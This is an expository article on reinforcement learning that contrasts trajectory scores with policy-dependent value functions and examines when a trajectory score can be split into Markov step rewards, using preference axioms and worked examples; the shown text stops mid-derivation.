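# Scoring whole trajectories and policy-dependent value functions in reinforcement learning

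## What are trajectories, returns and value functions?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. After the agent acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to make robots walk, train programs to play board games and fine-tune language models.

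There are two ways to evaluate numerically what such an agent does. One is to score the whole sequence of states and actions after a run ends. The other is to forecast, partway through, how the rest of the run will go, assuming the agent follows a certain rule from then on. A value function gives this forecast. The score and the forecast are easy to confuse, partly because the standard theory defines both in terms of the same rewards.

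### States, policies and trajectories

At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$. This move may be random. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

A model of this form, with rewards added, is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. This is less restrictive than it seems, because a modeller can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. Sometimes the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze sees the wall in front of it, but many places in the maze have such a wall. The agent then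 has to base its choice on its past observations and actions.

The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

A trajectory, written $\tau$, is the record of one run: $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$. Its probability is a product:

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

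The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by two factors for every step, one from the policy and one from the environment. The probabilities of all trajectories together form the trajectory distribution. Changing the policy changes this distribution even if the environment stays the same, but it doesn't change any single trajectory, which is a list of events.

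### Rewards and returns

The reward $r_t$ is a single number that the agent receives after its action at step $t$. In the simplest case it depends only on the current state and action: $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, where $R$ is the reward function. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the last. A robot that has to leave a maze might get −1 for each step it spends inside.

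The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even for a run that never ends. Discounting also makes an early reward worth more than a late one. Murphy interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

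The choice of $\gamma$ can change what counts as good behaviour, as a small example from Murphy shows. Five squares stand in a column, and the agent starts in the middle one. The run ends at the top or bottom square, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom one. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so both directions are worth 0. With $\gamma = 1$, both are worth 1, since an agent that goes up one square can still turn round and reach the bottom. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight down is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to prefer the shorter route.

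Once a trajectory is complete, its return is fixed, and adding up the rewards doesn't require knowing which policy produced the trajectory. The return is therefore one kind of trajectory score, a number assigned to a whole trajectory.

### Value functions

Before the run is over there is no return to add up, only an expectation of one. The value function of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

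The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over trajectories, each weighted by its probability under $\pi$. In words: $V_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from there on. A close relative fixes the first action as well:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a\right]$$

This is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the actions, weighted by how often $\pi$ takes them, is $V_\pi(s)$. The difference between the two is the advantage:

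$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The advantage function measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. Because it is a difference from an average, it averages to zero over the policy's actions.

In an invented example, a delivery robot can start by handing over its parcel at a near counter, for a reward of 5, or by entering a corridor, for a reward of 0. From the corridor it can turn towards a far counter, for a reward of 10, or into a dead end, for a reward of 0. Each choice always has the same result, so only three trajectories are possible. Policies A and B both choose the corridor half the time. In the corridor, policy A turns towards the far counter with probability 0.9, and policy B with probability 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9.

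| Trajectory | Rewards | Return | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near counter | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corridor, far counter | 0, 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Corridor, dead end | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| **Value of the start** | | | **6.55** | **3.40** |

The building, the rewards and the returns are the same for both policies. Yet the start is worth 6.55 under A and 3.40 under B, because B so often wastes the corridor. Entering the corridor has a Q value of 8.1 under A and 1.8 under B, while the near counter has a Q value of 5 under both. The advantage of entering the corridor is therefore +1.55 under A and −1.60 under B, so whether it is a good first step depends on what the robot will do next.

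One could compute such values by listing every trajectory, but in most problems there are far too many. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the list. It follows from the fact that a return is one reward plus the discounted return from the next step:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')\right]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the policy's choices and the environment's randomness. Under policy A, the value of the corridor is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the value of the start is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 9) = 6.55, as in the table.

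An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of every other policy in every state. Several policies may tie for the title, but they all share one value function, the optimal value function $V^*$. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, with the best action in place of the policy's average:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s')\right]$$

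For the robot, $V^*$ is 10 in the corridor and 9 at the start. These values don't change when the robot's actual policy changes, but they predict its return only if it acts optimally from then on. If it follows policy B, its expected return from the start is less than 9.

An agent seldom knows the transition probabilities, so it works with estimates of these functions. The simplest method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the policy many times and average the returns. Temporal difference learning instead updates the estimate after each step of a run, moving $V(s_t)$ a little towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, which includes the reward the agent actually received. The agent can then shift its policy towards the actions with the highest estimated Q, but this makes the estimates out of date, because they describe the old policy. Policy iteration, a classic algorithm, alternates between evaluating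 the policy and improving it until the policy stops changing.

### Where the reward comes from

All these definitions take the reward function as given. Barto (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning theory does not address how reward signals are generated. Santana (2025) writes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that a human expert typically provides the feedback, attaching positive rewards to desirable actions and negative rewards to undesirable ones. An external reward is a reward signal that the designer or the environment supplies for a task.

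Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually put the source of the reward in the environment, outside the agent, because the reward defines the task. An agent that could set its own reward at will could set it high and do nothing else. Barto and Şimşek argue in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that the learning problem has no coherent definition without a given reward function. The agent may still know how the reward is determined, since the boundary only marks what the agent controls. For example, a chess program can have an exact rule for which positions earn +1, but choosing moves that lead to them is still difficult.

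The agent is only the component that does the reward-based learning, so its boundary with the environment lies inside an animal's skin or a robot's casing. Barto warns against reading the agent in the diagram as a whole creature, because the rest of the body and much of the brain count as its environment. The part of the environment that issues the reward is called the critic, and Barto and Şimşek write, "The critic is in an animal's head." Food lies outside the animal, but the signal that makes food rewarding arises in its nervous system. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal.

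So "internal" cannot mean the same as "intrinsic", or every reward an animal gets would be intrinsic. Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for doing something for its own sake, and "extrinsic motivation" for doing it to reach a separate outcome. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan use the example of a child doing homework to show how this differs from the distinction between internal and external motivation. If the child fears punishment from the parents, the motivation is external and extrinsic. If the child believes that homework will lead to a dream job, the motivation is internal but still extrinsic, because the job is a separate outcome. If the child enjoys the maths problem, the motivation is both internal and intrinsic.

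Machines do not obviously enjoy maths problems, so Barto and Şimşek define the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation in terms of reward functions. An extrinsic reward function is designed for one particular problem, such as playing backgammon. An intrinsic reward function is meant to help with learning across a wide class of problems. In their experiment, an agent explored a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey, and one version of the intrinsic reward was proportional to the agent's error in predicting changes of light and sound. Oudeyer and Kaplan instead base the distinction on whether the reward measure ignores what the stimuli mean.

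I would not expect any such line to be sharp, and the work of Singh and colleagues gives a reason.

They judged reward functions by a separate fitness function, which assigns one number to an agent's whole history in its environment, and searched for the reward function whose learners had the highest fitness. The best reward functions produced both intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour. They found that the two lie on a continuum, depending on how directly the rewarded behaviour serves fitness, with no strict computational feature separating them.

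A value function is not an intrinsic reward, even though the agent computes it internally. Some agents have an "adaptive critic" that learns to predict the return, and a rise in its prediction can reinforce an action just as a reward would. Singh and colleagues compare this to secondary reward in animals, where a signal that predicts food becomes rewarding through learning. They class intrinsic reward as primary, meaning that it is built into the agent from the start. Without some primary reward, the adaptive critic would have nothing to predict.

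The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to both Sutton and Michael Littman. Much of the field works on the assumption that it is true, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify what goals must be like for it to hold.

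## How does scoring a whole trajectory differ from valuing a state and action?

Adding up rewards is one way to score a trajectory, but any rule that assigns each trajectory a number also works. For example, a judge might give 10 points to every run in which a robot delivers its parcel undamaged and 0 to every other run, without scoring individual steps. Such a rule is a function $U$, where $U(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$. As with the return, anyone with the rule and a record of the completed run can compute the score without knowing which policy produced the run or how likely it was.

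A value function can predict any such score, just as it predicts the return, and the prediction still depends on the agent's later actions and the environment's responses.

### The score, the objective and the forecast

A completed trajectory has one score, but a policy can produce many trajectories. To judge the policy, one averages their scores:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \pi)\, U(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(\tau)]$$

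$J(\pi)$ is the policy's objective. The policy affects it only through $p(\tau \mid \pi)$, the probability of each trajectory. In probability theory, any random quantity is a fixed function of the outcome, and chance only decides which outcome occurs. Santana gives the example of the number of heads in two coin tosses. A bent coin would change the average number of heads, but "heads, then tails" would still contain one head. Similarly, switching to another policy changes how likely each trajectory is, but not its score.

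For the forecast, let $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$ be the path so far. The value of taking action $a$ next is the conditional expectation of the same score:

$$Q^U_\pi(h_t, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U(\tau) \mid h_t,\, a_t = a\right]$$

For runs that end at step $T$, this is

$$Q^U_\pi(h_t, a) = \sum_{\tau \text{ continuing } (h_t, a)} U(\tau) \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k) \prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)$$

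The sum runs over every way of completing the path. Each completion has a fixed score, weighted by the environment's probabilities from step $t$ onwards and the policy's probabilities from step $t+1$ onwards. The weights leave out the policy's probability at step $t$ because $a$ is already given, and they leave out all earlier probabilities because those steps have already happened. The value therefore depends on the policy the agent follows from step $t+1$ onwards, but not on the policy that brought it to this point.

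Averaging $Q^U_\pi$ over the policy's next action gives $V^U_\pi(h_t)$, the expected value of $U(\tau)$ given the path so far. At the start of a run, its average over the starting states is $J(\pi)$. At the end, the trajectory is complete and $V^U_\pi$ equals $U(\tau)$. In between, it changes as events occur, but if the probabilities are right it has no predictable drift, because its value at each step is the probability-weighted average of its possible values at the next.

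| | Score $U$ | Objective $J$ | Value $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | A completed trajectory | A policy | The path so far and the next action |
| **What else it depends on** | Only the scoring rule | The scoring rule, the starting state and the transition probabilities | The scoring rule, the transition probabilities and the policy from then on |
| **Role** | Criterion for runs | Criterion for policies | Forecast for choosing actions |

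Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same separation in their definitions. The environment consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. An objective specification is anything that then allows the policies to be ranked. They compare 17 kinds of specification, none of which is a value function. One is an arbitrary function from trajectories to real numbers, with policies ranked by its average, and some of the others are functions of the policy itself.

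Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over trajectories and over probability distributions of trajectories, and they note that such goals "make no reference to the environment". The environment only limits which trajectories can happen and how often. A designer may choose a scoring rule with a particular environment in mind, but once the rule is fixed, changing the transition probabilities doesn't change any trajectory's score.

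### A choice between left and right

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going right ends the run with a score of 4. Going left leads to a second choice between a good branch that ends with a score of 10 and a bad branch that ends with 0. There are three possible trajectories, each with a fixed score.

If the agent picks the good branch with probability $q$, then

$$Q(\text{left}) = 10q + 0(1-q) = 10q, \qquad Q(\text{right}) = 4$$

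Going left is worth 2 when $q = 0.2$, so the agent should go right, and 9 when $q = 0.9$, so it should go left. The preferred first action changes at $q = 0.4$.

The scores already determine that threshold, as the way economists construct such scores shows. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes the construction, which is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. Getting an outcome in between for certain is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the utility of that outcome is the probability of the best one in the gamble. On a scale from 0 to 10, scoring "right" at 4 therefore means judging it as good as a 40% chance of the good branch. The scoring rule fixes how likely the good branch would have to be for left to be worth choosing,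 but how likely it actually is depends on the policy.

This is also why a ranking of the trajectories isn't enough. If the good branch scored 5 instead of 10, the order would be the same, but the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

If an agent with $q = 0.2$ goes left and happens to pick the good branch, its trajectory gets the highest possible score, even though going left was worth 2 and going right was worth 4. The score depends only on what happened, while the value of the choice also depends on what else could have happened and how likely it was.

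That uncertainty can come from the environment as well as from the agent's own later choices. If a slippery floor determined which branch the agent took, and the agent slid into the good one with probability 0.2, going left would again be worth 2.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the better policy depends on the environment, even though the rule for scoring a run stays the same. At every step, an agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Each time the agent takes action 2, the run has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, while always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If the run could not end early, always taking action 2 would be worth 2 and would be the better policy.

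"Completed" trajectories must also include runs that break off early. In the example, a run that breaks off after three steps is over, so $U$ must score it too. Here the score counts the rewards collected up to then, but a designer who regarded breaking off as a disaster could instead give the run a large penalty.

### Why the present state is not enough

The formula for $Q^U_\pi$ contains the whole path so far, while the formula for the ordinary $Q_\pi$ contains only the present state. For scores in general, the present state can't replace the path.

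Suppose a courier robot collects a parcel from depot A or depot B, then reaches a junction where it can turn north or south. Parcels from A belong in the north and parcels from B in the south. A correct delivery scores 10 and a wrong one 0. If the state records only the robot's position, turning north at the junction has no single value, because it scores 10 if the robot came from A and 0 if it came from B. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate this with an abstract diagram in which two routes meet in one state and then divide, and the better way onwards can depend on the route taken before.

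One could average over the routes. If the robot visits A 70% of the time, turning north is worth 7 on average and turning south is worth 3. A robot that acts on these averages always turns north and scores 7 on average, while a robot that remembers the depot scores 10. Oddly, the averages also depend on what the policy did before the junction, not only on what it does afterwards, so if the robot began to visit B more often, the value of turning north would fall. The forum post *ACI#8* defines the value of a state as this kind of weighted average, taken over all possible histories of the world that contain the state.

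Standard reinforcement learning can ignore the path because of how the return is built. Let $U$ be the return from the start of the run. At step $t$ it splits into the rewards already collected and those still to come:

$$U(\tau) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t G_t$$

If rewards and transitions depend only on the present state and action, and the policy only on the present state, then taking expectations gives

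$$Q^U_\pi(h_t, a) = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t Q_\pi(s_t, a)$$

The path so far adds the same amount for every action, and the factor $\gamma^t$ is also the same, so neither changes which action is best. The agent can therefore ignore how it got here. The courier's score can't be split this way at the junction, because the points for turning north depend on something that happened earlier.

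*Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) therefore gives up the usual values of states and actions when the reward depends on the full history. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps value functions but defines them over histories, as a "history value function" and a "history-action value function". The policy must also depend on the history. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011), a policy is a function from sequences of states to actions, since a policy based only on the present state could not distinguish the two parcels.

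Enlarging the state also works here. If the courier's state includes both its position and the depot it visited, the current state is enough. *ACI#8* objects that a state containing memories never recurs, so nobody can estimate its value by averaging over repeated visits. That is a fair objection to storing the whole history, but the name of a depot recurs often.

Deciding what to store is difficult. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chatbot whose user answers "yes". The meaning of that answer depends on the earlier conversation, and so does the reward, which is the user's satisfaction. Storing the entire conversation would always suffice, but the conversation grows with every turn. Their agent instead keeps a summary, which it updates at each step using the old summary, its last action and the new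 observation. Many earlier methods train such a summary to predict what the agent will observe next. Kar and colleagues train it together with the policy to increase the reward, arguing that accurate prediction may require a larger summary than the task does.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider an axiom that would make memory unnecessary. Under this axiom, the path that led to a state should not affect how one compares the futures that start from it. They argue that the present state in a Markov world contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. The courier's goal violates the axiom, even though it is reasonable to want parcels to reach the right address. Position alone was a poor description of the state, but studying the robot's movements would not have revealed this, because its position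 and action predict its next position perfectly. A state can therefore be sufficient for the transition probabilities and still omit information that affects the score.

### Is the return not already a trajectory score?

The return is already a score for a whole trajectory, so the contrast is between return and value, both of which belong to standard theory. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes them in ordinary notation. Its return function ranks trajectories and, by their average return, probability distributions over trajectories. Its expected return belongs to a policy and varies with the transition probabilities, the current state and the reward function. Wyeth and Hutter need only a small change to reach a general $U$. They write the usual value function as the expectation of the discounted sum of rewards, then replace that sum with another function of the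 trajectory. This makes the ordinary value function a special case and allows a wider choice of scores, including some that no reward for single steps reproduces.

The return is a trajectory score only if the trajectory determines the rewards. Suppose a slot machine pays out at random, and the record of a run lists only the machine's state and the pulls of the lever. Two identical records can then have different returns. Including the payouts in the record fixes this. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) defines the reward as a function of the agent's actions and observations, which can include payouts, so a record of those actions and observations determines the rewards.

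The terminology causes more confusion than the mathematics. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* uses "value" for the return, the rewards accumulated along one sequence of states. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, uses "value" for a forecast and "utility" for the number assigned to a history. A reader can tell whether a number is a return by checking if a change in the agent's policy could change it for the same completed run, since a return would stay the same.

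### Does the optimal value function escape the dependence?

The optimal value function $V^*$ is a harder case because it can be defined without naming a particular policy. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* defines optimal value as the supremum over all policies, or the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. $V^*$ therefore seems to be as independent of the policy as any trajectory score.

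It is independent of the agent's actual policy, but it still has to be computed from something. Hibbard's definition lists the ingredients. He writes $u(h)$ for the utility of a history $h$, $w$ for the discount, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ for the probability that the agent assigns to observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The value at time $t$ of a possible future history is then

$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

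where $|h|$ is the length of the history. As in the Bellman equation for $V^*$, the maximum over actions replaces the policy, but the utility $u$ and the probabilities $\rho$ are both still there. Hibbard specifies an agent by five things: $\rho$, $u$, $w$, the set of actions and the set of observations. The value function is not one of the five, because they determine it.

If the agent chooses the branch after going left, the optimal value of going left is 10, because an optimal agent always picks the good branch. If the slippery floor determines the branch, and the good one has probability 0.2, the optimal value of going left is 2 and going right is the best first action. The values differ because the dynamics differ, while the three trajectory scores are the same in both cases.

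The optimal values of the two first actions also do not determine the scores. When the agent chooses, these values are 10 and 4. They would still be 10 and 4 if the bad branch scored 9 instead of 0, although that change would make a large difference for any agent that sometimes takes the bad branch.

Optimal values assume optimal behaviour from then on. An agent that relies on them but later acts suboptimally is mistaking a value for a score, though only mildly. For example, if it goes left because that action's optimal value is 10, but then picks the good branch with probability 0.2, it gets 2 on average and gives up a certain 4.

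Sometimes no policy achieves the optimal value. In another example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can press a button once for a reward of $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$, with no discounting, so pressing one step later is always better. No policy gets 1, but for any number below 1, some policy gets more, so the optimal value is 1 until the agent presses. An agent that picks the action with the highest optimal value compares $1 - 1/t$ for pressing with 1 for waiting, so it waits at every step and gets no reward.

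Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so events very late in a run can change its score only very slightly. The button example violates this requirement because a run in which the agent never presses the button scores 0, while a run that is identical for a million steps and then includes a press scores almost 1.

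## When can a trajectory score be split into rewards for single steps?

The return is a sum of rewards for single steps. The courier robot's score could not be divided at the junction, but other scores may equal such a sum even if nobody wrote them that way. A designer with a trajectory score therefore needs to know whether it equals a sum of Markov rewards, each depending only on the latest step. If it does, the Bellman equation and the standard algorithms apply.

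### From preferences to a trajectory score

For Bowling and colleagues, a goal is a set of preferences over probability distributions of trajectories, or lotteries.

They adopt the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third option C is better than the same toss between B and C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is as good as B.

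Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the average of some trajectory score $U$. The score is unique except for its zero point and unit. Anyone who accepts the axioms therefore needs no extra assumption to use the average in the objective $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[U(\tau)]$.

Some reasonable goals can't be expressed as maximizing the average of a trajectory score, so there is no score to split into rewards. Suppose a taxi company wants the most fares on average, provided that average energy use stays within a budget. Plan A brings 1 fare and uses exactly the budget. Plan B brings 3 fares and exceeds the budget by one unit. Plan C brings no fares and uses one unit less than the budget. The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. But it prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance of A or C, because both stay within the budget on average and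 the first brings 1.5 fares while the second brings only 0.5. Mixing in C reverses the preference, which can't happen when plans are ranked by the average of a trajectory score. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the same form to show that constraints on averages can violate independence.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that trajectories are the right things to compare. Suppose a run risked entering a region where the agent might have performed badly, but didn't enter it. It is unclear whether to judge the run by what happened or by what could have happened, and the latter requires an assumption about how the agent would have behaved in that region. Pitis therefore defines preferences over "prospects", which are pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from it, the same pairs that a value function evaluates.

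A trajectory score can address part of this objection. The trajectory records the agent's actions, so a designer who dislikes risky driving can deduct points for driving close to the edge, even if the car stays on the road, but can't deduct points for what the agent would have done after a skid that never happened.

### Splitting the score with the whole past available

Once there is a score, a split into step rewards always exists, provided that each reward may depend on everything that came before. Let $h$ be the path so far and $x$ the next step, meaning one observation and one action. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for $x$ as the change it makes to the score:

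$$r(x; h) = U(h \cdot x) - U(h)$$

where $h \cdot x$ is the path $h$ followed by $x$. When one adds up these rewards over a run, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the score of the whole run minus the score of the empty one.

The formula needs scores for unfinished runs, which the designer can choose freely if the scoring rule covers only completed runs. If every unfinished run scores 0, the last step's reward is the entire score. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* instead gives each unfinished run the final score expected if a fixed reference policy took over from that point. Suppose the courier's reference policy turns north half the time. The expected score is then 5 until the junction and becomes 10 or 0 after the turn, so a correct turn gets a reward of +5 and a wrong one −5.

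The rewards depend on the reference policy used to make the forecasts, but in runs of a known, finite length they always add up to the trajectory score minus the forecast at the start. The agent can't influence that first forecast, so ranking the agent's policies by total reward gives exactly the same order as ranking them by score.

This can fail in runs that never end. Suppose a run scores 1 if the agent never presses a button and 0 if it ever does, and the reference policy is certain to press it eventually. The forecast is then 0 at every step, and so is every reward, even in a run where the agent never presses the button. A reference policy that never presses would avoid the problem, because pressing would then give a reward of −1. The post proves that any reference policy works if events far in the future make almost no difference to the score. With discounting, however, the rewards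 may have to grow without limit.

All these splits share a difficulty: the reward $r(x; h)$ depends on the history $h$. At the courier's junction, for example, the latest step doesn't reveal the depot. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such rewards, because doing so can require a complete memory of the run.

### The condition for Markov rewards

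To get rewards without the $h$, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose someone prefers future A to future B. The axiom concerns how strong this preference is if the same step $x$ comes before both futures. It requires that $x$ multiply the strength by a fixed number $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are:

$$U(x \cdot A) - U(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big[U(A) - U(B)\big]$$

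The original axiom requires two gambles to be equally good and uses no scores. One gives $x \cdot A$ with probability $1/(1+\gamma(x))$ and otherwise B. The other gives $x \cdot B$ with the same probability and otherwise A. If $\gamma(x) = 1$, both are fair coin tosses. For example, let $x$ be an hour of waiting, A a successful delivery and B a failed one. The axiom then requires indifference between waiting before the success and waiting before the failure.

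Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the score has this form, with the empty trajectory scoring 0:

$$U(x \cdot \tau) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\, U(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is everything that follows $x$. To derive the formula from the axiom, let $B$ be the empty trajectory. The axiom's equation becomes $U(x \cdot A) - U(x) = \gamma(x)\,U(A)$, and calling $U(x)$ the reward $r(x)$ gives the formula. Conversely, if the score has this form, subtracting $U(x \cdot B)$ from $U(x \cdot A)$ cancels $r(x)$ and leaves the axiom.

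Applying the formula repeatedly turns the score into a sum:

$$U(x_1 x_2 x_3 \cdots) = r(x_1) + \gamma(x_1)\,r(x_2) + \gamma(x_1)\gamma(x_2)\,r(x_3) + \cdots$$

The score is the ordinary discounted return if $\gamma(x)$ is the same number below 1 for every step, and a plain sum of rewards if $\gamma(x)$ is always 1. If $\gamma(x) = 0$ at some step, nothing after that step affects the score, just as if the episode had ended there.

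The discount factor thus follows from the preferences, whereas in practice engineers often choose it for convenience. The reward $r(x)$ is the score of taking step $x$ once. If it isn't zero, the score of taking the step twice determines the discount, because $U(x \cdot x) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,r(x)$. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm along these lines that sorts single and doubled steps by preference, then finds the gambles at which neither option is preferred. Its running time depends on the number of observations and actions, but not on the length of the runs.

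The courier's goal violates the fifth axiom. After depot A, turning north scores 10 points more than turning south, and after depot B it scores 10 points less. No pair of multipliers between 0 and 1 can produce both results, whatever the preference between the two turns by themselves.

### How far may a step rescale the future?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive nearly the same formula from memorylessness, the axiom that the path to a state should not affect how one compares the futures starting there. Their theorem gives each step a reward $r(x)$ and a positive multiplier $m(x)$, which may exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom without the upper limit on $\gamma(x)$, except when the multiplier is zero.

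Either way, the path so far doesn't change which future is best, just as with the ordinary return. If the environment is also Markov and every policy has a well-defined value, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

Stronger axioms give simpler scores. Additivity makes the score a plain sum of rewards, so if some parts of a trajectory are fixed, the agent can ignore them while optimising the rest. Path-obliviousness goes further and makes only the first and last states count. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, because a win counts the same however the player reached it, and contrast it with gymnastics, where the whole performance counts.

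| Condition added to the four axioms | Score of step $x$ followed by $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | $r(x) + m(x)\,U(\tau)$, with $m(x) > 0$ |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r(x) + \gamma(x)\,U(\tau)$, with $0 \le \gamma(x) \le 1$ |
| Additivity | $r(x) + U(\tau)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{last state}) - \phi(\text{first state})$, for some function $\phi$ |

Pitis derives a similar formula for prospects from seven axioms. They include versions of the four above and dynamic consistency, which requires one to prefer the same plan before and after taking an action. His example of an agent walking along a cliff shows why a single fixed discount factor can be too restrictive.

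The agent walks forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Jumping immediately from the middle to the low path is worth 80, and doing so one step later is worth 70. Jumping from the high path to the middle and then immediately to the low path is worth 70, or 60 if the agent first takes one more step on the high path.

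Suppose the discount factor is always 0.9. A step on the middle path must then have a reward of −2, because 70 = −2 + 0.9 × 80. A step on the high path must have a reward of −3, because 60 = −3 + 0.9 × 70. Repeated forever, these rewards give the middle path a value of −20 and the high path a value of −30, which are both wrong and in the wrong order. All the values are correct if the discount factor can vary, with a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5 for a step on the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875 for a step on the middle path.

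Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, some Markov reward with a fixed discount reproduces that policy and its value. This reward can still rank the other policies incorrectly, as in the cliff example. This matters because an agent may never find the optimal policy and may have to choose among worse ones.

Pitis disagrees with Bowling and colleagues about multipliers above 1. An older argument from economics rules them out because repeating such a step forever could make the score grow without limit. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about runs that can't happen, such as a chess game in which a pawn keeps repeating the same move. If the walker slips off the high path half the time, a multiplier of 1.5 on that path averages 0.75 per step, and the expected score stays finite. I find this convincing for a known environment, but less so for a goal that a designer wants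 to carry from one environment to another, since a run that is impossible in the first may be possible in the second.

### Two picks from the same situation

Suppose an agent picks A or B, returns to exactly the same situation, and picks again. The run scores 1 if the two picks differ and 0 if they are the same. To give step rewards the best possible chance, let the rewards for the first pick, $r_1$, differ from those for the second, $r_2$. They would have to satisfy

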